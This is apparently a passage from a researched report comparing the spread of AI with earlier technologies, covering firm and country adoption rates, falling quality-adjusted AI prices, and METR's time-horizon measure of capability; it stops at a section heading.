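Payment records don't depend on what survey respondents know. Ramp, a business spending platform, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a rate of 55.9% for September 2026 from Ramp's index of more than 85,000 businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but the index covers only Ramp's customers, who chose a modern spending platform and may be more willing than most firms to pay for software. Ramp also misses free chatbots and AI features inside other programs, so its figure could understate AI use among its customers and still overstate it across the economy.

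The highest figure comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that nearly nine in ten respondents worked at organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function. According to Benaich, McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June 2026, and 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. This resembles the last row of the invented economy. The survey is useful for understanding large organisations, but much less useful for understanding the firms with fewer than 50 employees that make up 95% of American businesses.

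### How far use goes inside firms

The surveys agree much more closely on how extensively firms use AI than on how many firms use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57% of firms that use AI use it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions on the Census list. The most common are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and purchasing are the least common. Among firms where employees use generative AI, the most common tasks are writing and editing (85%), searching for information (50%) and analysing documents (47%). About two-thirds of these firms limit it to three tasks or fewer. The NC Department of Commerce notes that most firms using AI have made no operational changes to support it.

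Executives are light users too. More than two-thirds of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI in a typical week, but the average is only 1.5 hours, compared with a rough estimate of six hours for American workers who use it weekly.

In Britain the share of firms using AI has nearly tripled since September 2023, but the average number of AI technologies per adopting firm has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. The ONS began asking about the extent of use in June 2026, and just 10% of adopters with ten or more employees described their use as extensive. Firms with fewer than ten employees are less likely to have adopted AI, but 17% of those that have use it extensively, compared with 9% of adopters with 250 or more employees. A two-person design studio can change most of its work in a week, while a large company may count as an adopter because one department uses AI. Large firms were also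 more often unsure how extensively they used it.

In Willison's averages for American firms, AI use is slightly higher among firms with one to four employees (23.3%) than among those with five to nine (21.1%), and then climbs steadily with size. Among the largest firms, it went from about 30% in February 2026 to about 40% in October, so the apparent decline of summer 2025 looks like a pause at most.

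Industry makes a larger difference. In May 2026 AI use stood at 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, and at about 14% in retail. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, it reaches 50% to 60%. Health care is near the middle, despite its reputation for caution. Kent Applied's chart shows use among health care and social assistance businesses rising from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% in early October 2026, slightly above the national rate at both dates. Ramp's data rank the sector below manufacturing and retail, possibly because clinics get AI through medical software they already pay for, which Ramp's data would not show. The official health care category also leaves out some likely heavy users. Allen notes that drug companies count as manufacturers and life-science research firms as professional services.

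### What holds firms back

American firms that do not plan to adopt AI most often say that it does not apply to their business. The next most common reason is not knowing what AI can do, according to the NC Department of Commerce, and firms cite both reasons more often than cost or technical readiness. The two are hard to tell apart, because a firm that does not know what AI can do cannot easily judge whether it applies.

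A British government survey suggests that some of these judgements are changing. For the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers telephoned 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that 32% used at least one AI technology, up from 16% a year earlier. The share of firms that considered AI irrelevant to them fell from 51% to 38% over the same period. Adopters' main difficulty was skills, with 67% citing limited expertise or a poor understanding of what to use AI for. Among firms that had not adopted AI, 65% saw no clear business case or proven return. But only 14% of all businesses rated AI tools as highly or critically important to their operations.

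The ONS also finds that lack of expertise is among the most common barriers, but a much smaller share of firms report it. It was most common among firms with 100 to 249 employees, where about 18% said it had delayed adoption in the previous three months. Among firms with ten or more employees, 41% reported no barrier. The ONS asks what has recently delayed adoption, which is a stricter test than asking what makes AI difficult. Firms that lack expertise mostly respond by training their existing staff, which takes longer than opening an account with an AI tool. Only 11% of British firms with ten or more employees have given AI training to more than half of their workforce.

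### Electric motors, office computers and the cloud

The table compares AI with three earlier technologies by their logistic growth rate r, assuming a ceiling of 100%. The historical figures are rounded and come from American manufacturing censuses, the Current Population Survey and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The figure for hours with AI is an estimate from Bick and colleagues.

| Technology | Measure | Change | r per year |
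|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, US | Share of mechanical power in factories | 5% (1899) to 80% (1929) | 0.14 |
| Computers, US | Share of workers using one at work | 25% (1984) to 50% (1997) | 0.08 |
| Cloud computing, EU | Share of firms with 10+ employees buying it | 19% (2014) to 45% (2023) | 0.14 |
| AI, UK | Share of firms with 10+ employees using it | 12% (2023) to 35% (2026) | 0.50 |
| AI, US | Share of firms using it in any function | 17% (2025) to 25% (2026) | 0.50 |
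| AI, US | Share of work hours with AI assistance | 4% (2024) to 6% (2026) | 0.3 |

Eurostat's figures on cloud computing, in which firms rent computing power and software over the internet, are the closest match for the British AI figures because both cover firms with at least ten employees. On these figures, AI is spreading more than three times as fast as cloud computing did. Part of that gap arises because the ONS also counts free AI tools, while Eurostat counted only firms that bought cloud services. Free software is the most common way that British manufacturing, retail and hospitality firms get AI.

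The row for electric motors measures integration, as the share of factory power that motors supplied. The nearest measure for AI is the share of work hours in which people use it. That share has grown about twice as fast as the motors' share did. It passed 5% within four years of ChatGPT's release, while motors took about 17 years from the opening of the Pearl Street power station. But a motor fully replaced steam power for the machine it drove, while an hour of work counted as using AI may include only a few minutes of help. Adoption by firms is thus following the same kind of curve, but faster. Integration may also be faster, though by a smaller and less certain margin.

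Earlier technologies offer little guidance on the gap between workers and firms, because few employees could bring their own motor or computer to work, so firms had to buy first. With AI, workers often start using it first, and employers have not yet clearly begun to catch up. Between November 2025 and May 2026, use at work rose from about 41% to 45% of American workers, and use by firms rose from about 17% to 20%, so the gap widened slightly. Bonney and colleagues had reported in the spring that firms expected a rate of about 22% by autumn, but it reached 24.6% by October.

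## Is generative AI spreading between countries faster than earlier technologies did?

For most of the past two centuries, new technologies reached poorer countries decades after they reached richer ones, and people in poorer countries then used them less. Generative AI has largely removed that delay, since people almost anywhere with an internet connection could try ChatGPT within days of its release. It is harder to tell whether the gap in use is also closing. That gap probably matters more, because a country gains little from a technology that few people use.

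### How economists separate arrival from use

Historical records rarely show when a country got its first telephone or tractor. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn therefore infer the date from the shape of later usage data. On a logarithmic scale, electricity production in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya rises steeply at first and then bends towards steadier growth. The four lines look like one curve that has shifted later in time and downwards by different amounts. Comin and Mestieri describe such curves with this formula, simplified here:

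y(t) = b1 + b2·t + b3·ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of how much of the technology a country uses in year t, and τ is the year of invention. D is the adoption lag, the years between the invention and its arrival in that country. The parameters b2 and b3 are the same for every country. Comin and Mestieri estimate them from the United States, Britain and France, which have long and reliable records. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller b1 moves it down. After a correction for the lag, a smaller b1 indicates a lower intensity of use.

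The method works because growth slows with the time since arrival. Under the formula, use grows at a yearly rate of b2 + b3/(t − τ − D). Suppose an inventor builds a machine in 1900, b2 is 0.02 and b3 is 1. If use of the machine in one country is growing by 7% a year in 1950, then 1/(50 − D) must equal 0.05, so D is 30 and the machine arrived in 1930. Suppose a leading country got it in 1910. The 20-year difference in arrival alone would leave the later country with half as many machines as the leader in 1950. If it has only a quarter as many, the remaining factor of two reflects a difference in intensity.

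The full version also adjusts for income, because richer countries buy more of most things. Intensity therefore means use relative to the size of the economy. The estimates are unreliable when the data begin long after a technology arrived, because the curve has already straightened by then.

### Shorter waits and wider gaps in use

WIPO applied this method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, adding electric cars, solar and wind power, and three generations of mobile networks to the earlier data. It kept the 57% of technology-country pairs that gave plausible and precise estimates. The average adoption lag was 41 years, ranging from 117 years for mechanised spindles to two years for 4G networks.

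| Technology | Invention date used | Average lag, years | Intensity in the average country, relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 3G networks (coverage) | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G networks (coverage) | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

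Adoption lags shortened by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, or by two-thirds over a century. They shortened faster in developing economies (1.2%) than in advanced ones (0.7%), so the gap in arrival times between them narrowed.

Poorer countries got newer technologies sooner but fell further behind in how much they used them. A WIPO regression that separates developing from advanced economies puts average use in developing economies at 44% of the advanced level. WIPO also gives a figure of 53%, but the average behind it includes the advanced economies. Comin and Mestieri found that use in non-Western countries, relative to Western ones, was about 0.5% lower for each year later a technology was invented. WIPO finds a smaller decline of 0.3% per year for technologies invented before 1990.

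WIPO reports that this divergence has reversed for inventions since 1990, which would be good news for AI, but its estimate is based only on 2G, 3G and 4G. The data for these include everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Cellphones, personal computers and the internet still show the usual gap. Living within range of a network is like being able to open a chatbot, which requires much less than using one regularly.

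### Which countries use AI most?

WIPO did not estimate a lag or intensity for generative AI because the data cover too few years. It instead summarises a web-traffic study by Liu and Wang of the World Bank. The United States produced more than 70% of global traffic to generative AI services at launch, but about 25% a month later. Its share then settled near 20%, about five times its share of the world's population. India, Brazil, Indonesia, the Philippines and Mexico used these services far more than their GDP or electricity consumption would predict.

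The broadest recent figures are Microsoft's estimates of the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. The edition for the second quarter of 2026 covers 147 economies (MediaPost, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls*, 2026). It puts the share at 18.8% worldwide, 73.3% in the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% in Singapore and 13.4% in Thailand (summarized by InfoQuest, 2026). The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, ranks only 21st at 33.0% (IT之家, *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026). South Korea is ahead at 40.6%. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) links the leading countries' success to early investment in digital infrastructure, AI skills and government use.

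Microsoft also groups countries into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. Between the second half of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, AI use rose from 24.7% to 28.8% in the North and from 14.1% to 16.2% in the South. The gap widened from 10.6 to 12.6 percentage points, which Microsoft describes as a growing divide. But use in the South was 57% of the Northern level at the start and 56% at the end, so the relative gap hardly changed.

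A widening gap in percentage points is normal early in diffusion, even if later adopters will eventually catch up. If two countries follow the same S-curve a few years apart, the gap between them grows while the leader is on the steep part and closes after the leader levels off. The data on European firms are similarly ambiguous. Bick and colleagues report that the standard deviation of AI use across countries rose from 4.9 percentage points in 2021 to 10.0 in 2025, but average use in the EU rose proportionally more, from 8% to 20%.

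The South's 56% and WIPO's historical average are almost identical but measure different things. WIPO measures intensity relative to GDP, so the gap per person was even larger for most older technologies. Measured per person, generative AI is unusually evenly spread, though Microsoft counts users and does not measure how heavily they use AI.

### Does the United States really trail Europe?

Microsoft's ranking puts France close to 50%, well above the United States, but a survey of workers found the opposite order. For *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues asked the same questions of about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in January and February 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32% in the six European countries. France, Germany and Italy had the lowest rates. Americans also led all six countries in use outside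 work, so the survey's focus on work cannot explain the conflict.

Microsoft's method may explain the low American rank. According to the news site CoinGeek, Microsoft starts with usage data from its own products and adjusts for each country's mix of operating systems and devices, so it has to infer much of what people do on phones and on other companies' computers. Its figure for the United States is 33.0%, a little over half the 61.8% of adults who told Bick and colleagues in May 2026 that they used generative AI. If the method undercounts some countries more than others, both the levels and the ranking will be wrong. The Emirates and Singapore lead by so much that they are probably heavy users, but the American rank of 21st deserves little confidence.

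Americans use AI at work more than Europeans do, and differences in the mix of workers and firms account for just over half of the gap. Bick and colleagues estimated how AI use varies with education, age, sex, occupation, industry and firm size among Americans, then applied those relationships to each European workforce. Over both rounds of their survey, the six European countries trailed the United States by an average of 10.9 percentage points, and the mix accounted for 6.1 of those points. Occupation, industry and firm size contributed about two-thirds of the 6.1 points, and workers' personal characteristics the rest. The mix explains the whole gap for Sweden but none of it for Britain. Price does not explain the gap, since a ChatGPT Plus subscription costs $20 a month in the United States and about €20 plus tax in Europe, and the basic version is free in both.

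Management may account for much of the remaining gap. Workers were more likely to use AI if their employers rewarded performance, promoted people for it and dealt with poor work. These employers also encouraged AI use more often. When Bick and colleagues added encouragement to the calculation, they could account for nearly all of the transatlantic gap. Staff also used AI more where employers provided AI tools, but training made no clear difference. The causation is uncertain, since managers may encourage AI most where their staff already find it useful. Still, the result fits earlier economic research that linked American firms' larger gains from computers and software in the 1990s and 2000s to their management practices.

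### Italy and the United States on both measures

Italy shows that a country can have no adoption lag and still use a technology much less. ChatGPT became available in Italy and the United States at the same time. Italy's data protection authority forced a suspension for about four weeks in spring 2023, but that was too short to explain differences in use three years later.

By early 2026, 26% of Italian workers used generative AI for their jobs, which was 60% of the American share. The gap in working time was wider, with Americans using AI for 5.2% of all work hours, more than three times the Italian rate. These figures imply that the average American user spent about 12% of working time with AI, and the average Italian user less than 7%. Italy's smaller share of users and their lower use contributed about equally to the gap in hours.

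Comin and Mestieri describe a way to measure this gap in years, the usage lag, which is how long ago the United States had the level of use that another country has now. Uruguay's electricity production per person in 1990 matched the American level of 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain's lag for personal computers in 2002 was 13 years. About 32% of American workers were using generative AI in 2024, according to Bick and colleagues' corrected figures, so Italy's lag in early 2026 was at least a year and a half.

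No lag can be longer than the technology has existed, so a new technology can only have short lags. Italy's lag behind the United States was about half of the three years since ChatGPT's release. Measured from the invention dates in the table, Spain's lag in personal computers was a little under half of the technology's age, and Uruguay's lag in electricity was a little over a third. Relative to the technology's age, Italy is no closer to the United States than those countries were.

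### Where access is still missing

Many people cannot use generative AI even though it is technically available worldwide. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use it, and finds the fastest adoption where connectivity is strongest. WIPO also cites shortages of digital skills and data centres in low-income countries. Because generative AI depends on existing networks, its spread is limited by some of the same infrastructure problems that delayed earlier technologies.

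Language is a newer obstacle. A tractor works equally well whatever language its driver speaks, but many AI systems perform best in English. This gap may be closing. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) attributes part of the recent growth in AI use in Asia to better performance in Asian languages.

Politics and company policy can also block access. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China or Russia at launch, so people there had to find a way round the restriction or wait for a domestic alternative. Such blocks distort the data, because people who connect through a virtual private network, which hides their location, can appear in web traffic as users in another country. Figures from a single AI company miss people who use only rival products. A low count could therefore mean that people in a country do not want AI, cannot get it or are using a product the figures leave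 out.

### Is an adoption lag near zero a break with the past?

Generative AI reached countries much sooner than one of WIPO's historical trends predicts and somewhat sooner than another. WIPO's regression for all its technologies implies that something invented in 2022 would typically take about eight years to reach a country. Its regression for inventions since 1990 implies about a year and a half, but relies on only three mobile technologies.

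Changing the invention date narrows the difference further. WIPO dates the internet from 1983, long before most people could use it, but dates 4G from its commercial launch. Generative AI's lag is almost zero if counted from ChatGPT, but about two years for most countries, the same as 4G's, if counted from GPT-3 in 2020. Generative AI therefore arrived faster, but as part of an existing trend toward shorter lags. That trend is almost over, because a lag cannot fall below zero. Other free websites launched in 2022 could have reached most countries just as quickly.

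The way generative AI's improvements reach users is a larger change from electricity or the tractor. In Comin and Mestieri's model, the adoption lag also measures how far the best version available in a country is behind the newest in the world. Countries that got machines late also tended to use older models. An AI company can update its service on the same day in every country it serves, although free users may get a weaker version. Software companies could already do this, but generative AI may be the first general-purpose technology to spread this way from the start.

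If delivery over existing devices had broken the historical pattern, generative AI would have come into wide use in rich and poor countries at almost the same time. Access came almost at once, but three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, only about one in six working-age people in the Global South used generative AI. Early arrival followed by unequal use is what we would expect from the historical record. We can't yet tell whether the inequality will last, because early data do not show how high use will eventually rise in each country.

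## Is AI getting cheaper faster than earlier technologies did?

AI companies charge software developers by the token, a piece of text usually a little shorter than a word. In 2020 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens of input to GPT-3. By early 2025 Google charged $0.10 for the same amount of input to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports this as a 600-fold drop. The drop would be larger if it accounted for the improvement in quality, and accounting for how many tokens each model needs to finish a job could make it larger or smaller.

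### How to price a product that keeps changing

A quality-adjusted price is the lowest price at which any product reaches a fixed level of performance. For AI, researchers pick a benchmark (a standard test) and a score, then track the price of the cheapest model that scores at least that well. The table shows this price for GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using data from Epoch AI.

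| Release | Cheapest model so far to match GPT-4 | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell more than 300-fold in 21 months. The first and last prices alone imply a 27-fold fall per year, while Epoch AI's trend line through all six models gives 40-fold. Most of the drop came in less than eleven weeks in spring 2024. The required score was also low, since guessing on the four-option questions would get about 25% right.

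Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score was falling 9-fold to 900-fold per year, depending on the score and on which of six benchmarks was used. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI doubted that they would last. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) put the trend very roughly at 5- to 10-fold per year. That paper treats the 2025 estimates as weak evidence, partly because they exclude reasoning models, which use many more tokens per answer.

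More recent studies therefore calculate the cost of running the whole test, multiplying the number of tokens a model uses by the price per token. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of achieving a given score fell 5- to 10-fold per year between April 2024 and November 2025. They counted only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost was falling 13-fold per year, and claimed in its headline that AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology. Zhu (2026) writes in *The Price of Intelligence* that this estimate covers the period since 2023 and uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget for each level of performance.

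### Prices across the whole market

Only customers who keep switching to the cheapest adequate model would see price falls that large. To measure inflation, statisticians need an average over everything on sale. The usual method follows the price of each product over time. With this method, Zhu found that AI prices fell by only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. But AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and this method misses the improvement.

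Zhu therefore used a hedonic regression, a technique that economists developed for products such as computers:

log p = α + β·θ + δ

Here p is a model's list price per token, θ is its capability, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how much prices rise with capability. δ takes a different value each month, and its changes show how prices move when capability is held constant. The average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but rising capability alone would have raised it by 0.58 a year. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price decline of about 40% (95% confidence interval 10% to 59%). All of the decline came in 2025, and quality-adjusted prices were roughly flat from January to July 2026.

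Du's results are similar. Prices of economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, had a half-life of 1.10 years, equivalent to a fall of 47% a year. Prices of mid-tier models, which cost up to $5, had a half-life of 1.55 years, or a fall of 36% a year. The fits are weak, with time explaining only 19% of the variation in economy prices and 31% in mid-tier prices. Flagship models, which cost more than $5, showed no clear trend, partly because Du sorts models by price instead of quality. When a company offers last year's best performance for $2, the new model counts as mid-tier, so its low price isn't included in the flagship average.

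Averaging over the market can't fully explain the gap between Zhu's 40% fall and Epoch AI's 13-fold fall (92%). In Zhu's data, even the lowest token price among models above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. Zhu also covers a later period and prices tokens instead of whole tasks. The choice of models matters too, because for 56 models sold through the marketplace OpenRouter in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell by 86% a year, or by 95% when Zhu weighted models by customer use.

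### Light, solar panels, batteries and transistors

The economist William Nordhaus compiled the longest record of a quality-adjusted price. His *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996) tracks the price of a fixed quantity of light from tallow candles to fluorescent bulbs. Between 1800 and 1992, that price fell more than 3,000-fold after inflation. If the price of AI fell 13-fold per year, it would match that decline in a little over three years.

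Farmer and Lafond found that solar panel prices had fallen about 10% a year since 1980. Ziegler and Trancik (2021) estimated in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline* that lithium-ion battery prices fell 13% a year between 1992 and 2016. For transistors, Du uses Moore's law as a benchmark, under which the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two years. Du also notes that, according to Nordhaus, computing sometimes became cheaper even faster.

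| Technology | What the price buys | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Light, 1800–1992 | A fixed quantity of light | 4% |
| Solar panels, since 1980 | A watt of capacity | 10% |
| Lithium-ion batteries, 1992–2016 | A unit of storage | 13% |
| Transistors, under Moore's law | A unit of computing | 29% |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | A unit of computing | 33% |
| AI models, 2025–2026 (Zhu) | A token at constant capability | 40% |
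| AI models, 2024–2025 (Gundlach and colleagues) | A given test score | 80–90% |
| AI models, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | A given level of performance | 92% |

The comparison favours AI because the periods differ greatly in length. A two-century average for light includes decades in which candles hardly improved, while the AI figures cover a few years of intense investment. But even computing, the fastest of the earlier technologies, would have needed about seven years under Moore's law to match a 13-fold fall.

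### What has made AI cheaper

Better chips explain only a small part of the fall. Epoch AI divided the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them. This measure of performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%). It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use the manufacturers' specifications, so gains in practice may differ.

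The performance per dollar of AI chips is improving at close to the historical pace. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Performance doubled every 1.4 to 1.7 years in the number formats most relevant to AI, while launch prices doubled about every five years. Performance per dollar therefore doubled every 2 to 2.5 years, compared with 1.7 years in Epoch AI's recent data.

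To separate the other causes, Gundlach and colleagues used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition between hosting companies should keep the prices of these models close to the cost of running them. Among the most cost-effective models on GPQA Diamond, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold per year overall and 4.6-fold for open-weight models. The ratio of these two figures, about 1.15, gives a rough estimate of the effect of shrinking profit margins. Assuming that hardware costs fell by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, the rest is algorithmic progress:

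5.3 ≈ 1.43 (hardware) × 1.15 (margins) × 3.2 (algorithms)

On AIME, a test based on a mathematics competition, the same calculation gives a factor of 2.5 for margins and 3.3 for algorithms. These estimates are imprecise. For open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, the 90% confidence interval is 2.2-fold to 9.6-fold.

Much of what the calculation attributes to algorithms comes from smaller models. Gundlach and colleagues explain in an earlier analysis that the cost of producing a token depends mainly on how many of its parameters (adjustable numbers) a model uses to produce it. Developers can train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation) or build a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, which reduces the computation per token about 18-fold. Other techniques lower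 the cost per parameter, for example by storing intermediate results for reuse.

Competition cannot keep lowering prices at this rate, because margins can fall only until prices reach cost. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a reasoning model for $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for its o1 model. Du takes this as evidence that much of the earlier price reflected market power. Du also attributes almost none of the overall fall in prices to hardware, which is hard to reconcile with how much chips have improved.

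### What is AI's learning rate?

If Wright's law holds, annual price falls are a poor basis for comparing AI with solar panels, because AI production may be growing much faster than solar production did. Two readings are enough to calculate the law's exponent b:

b = ln(fall in price) / ln(rise in cumulative output)

If the price of AI falls tenfold while its cumulative output rises tenfold, b is 1 and the learning rate, 1 − 2^(−b), is 50%. That is far higher than the rate for solar panels, about 20%, at which a tenfold rise in cumulative output only roughly halves the price. But if AI's cumulative output rose a thousandfold while its price fell tenfold, b would be one third and the learning rate 21%, about the same as for solar panels or rocket launches.

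Nobody has published a complete count of the tokens that AI systems have produced. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* provides a rough substitute, reporting that the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year. The table shows the learning rate that each price series would imply if cumulative output grew at that pace or faster.

| Price series | Output grows 4.6-fold a year | 10-fold | 100-fold |
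|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: 40% fall | 21% | 14% | 7% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low: 5-fold fall | 52% | 38% | 22% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high: 10-fold fall | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Epoch AI: 13-fold fall | 69% | 54% | 32% |

The estimate depends about equally on the choice of price series and the growth of output. A proper estimate would need monthly token counts from every major AI company since the first commercial models. The counts would have to include the hidden tokens of reasoning models, the companies' own use, and tokens from open-weight models that people run on private computers. Researchers would also need to sort tokens by the capability of the model that produced them, because a quality-adjusted price requires a quality-adjusted quantity.

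Tokens may also be the wrong measure of experience. Solar manufacturers learn by making panels, but AI companies probably learn more from training models than from answering customers' questions. Training compute, an alternative measure, has grown about 5-fold per year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but no theory determines which of the two Wright's law should use.

### Leaked tests and longer answers

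If a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, a small, cheap model can score well without being able to do comparable work. Zhu tested nine of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale and found that six behaved differently for newer models, as they would if the questions had leaked. Excluding those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated gaps in capability between them. The estimated annual price decline shrank from 40% to 29% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. When measurement error was handled differently, the decline shrank from 59% to 32%.

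If leaks inflated the faster series by the same proportion as in the worse of those two cases, the 5-fold annual fall would shrink to 2-fold and the 13-fold fall to 3-fold. Both would still be faster than Moore's law. This is only a rough test, because nobody knows whether the same proportion applies. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, which would also make progress look faster than it is.

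Price series that track only the price per token can be seriously misleading, because the number of tokens used per task also changes. A reasoning model that costs half as much per token but writes ten times as many tokens is five times as expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this error by measuring the cost of the whole test. Token use can also fall. Epoch AI compared two models that solved about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, but its total cost was about a third of o4-mini's.

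Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task across the market, but could not establish that it had fallen. Zhu had only one set of token counts, taken in summer 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months as well. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they neither confirm nor contradict its 13-fold estimate.

### Why bills keep rising

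The best available performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold per year. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed cost was about half as fast as progress overall. The most extreme case they cite is OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI.

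The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the rising cost of AI agents could limit what AI can replace. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year, but each task also costs three times as much, they gain no price advantage over human workers. Epoch AI replies that the high cost is temporary. In its example, a piece of software that AI could first build for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years, if prices fall at the fastest estimated rate. Both can be right, because the price of a given level of performance can fall sharply while the price of the best available performance rises.

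Total spending has also risen steeply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending can rise while prices fall if usage grows fast enough. People spent far more on computers in 2000 than in 1970, although each calculation had become vastly cheaper.

### Which prices break the historical range?

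The strongest candidate for a faster decline than in earlier technologies is the cost of reaching a fixed test score. Even the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates is well above the long-run rate of decline for computing, and their method accounts for longer answers. The prices of earlier technologies also fell exponentially, but more slowly. How much faster AI's cost is falling is uncertain because benchmarks have leaked into training data.

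The average quality-adjusted price of tokens is not clearly falling faster than the prices of earlier technologies did. Zhu's estimate of a 40% annual decline is higher than the 29% implied by Moore's law, but its confidence interval includes rates well below 29%. Chip performance per dollar is improving at a rate within the range of earlier technologies, and its recent growth is statistically compatible with Moore's law. AI's learning rate can't yet be measured because that requires token counts.

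The price series that fall fast also cover only a few years. Prices in Zhu's index fall in steps as new models arrive, so the flat first half of 2026 could be a pause between steps or the start of a slowdown.

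## Is AI capability growing exponentially, or levelling off?

The price of last year's performance can fall whether the best models are improving quickly or slowly. Their progress is hard to measure because they soon answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, and their scores then stop rising even if they keep improving. Researchers have therefore built two measures with no maximum score. One expresses the difficulty of a task as the time a skilled person needs for it, and the other combines dozens of benchmarks into a single index. Both show progress speeding up around 2024. It is harder to tell from these measures whether progress will soon level off.

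### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tracks the time horizon of AI models. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate.
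2. An AI model attempts the same tasks several times each, with the same instructions, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve to each model's results that relates its chance of success to the length of the task. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.
4. METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and fits a trend, whose slope gives the doubling time.

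The curve in the third step is a logistic regression on the logarithm of task length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the length of the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The parameter β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model should succeed in half of its attempts at one-hour tasks, 80% at six-minute tasks and 20% at ten-hour tasks. METR fits this logistic curve to success against task length, whether or not AI progress is logistic over time.

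The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of the tasks that take an employee two hours. The people METR timed were new to the project, so their times are closer to a new hire's than to an experienced colleague's. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic marking, which most office work lacks.

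Even within the test, the 50% success rate averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

### Doubling times and the end of the series

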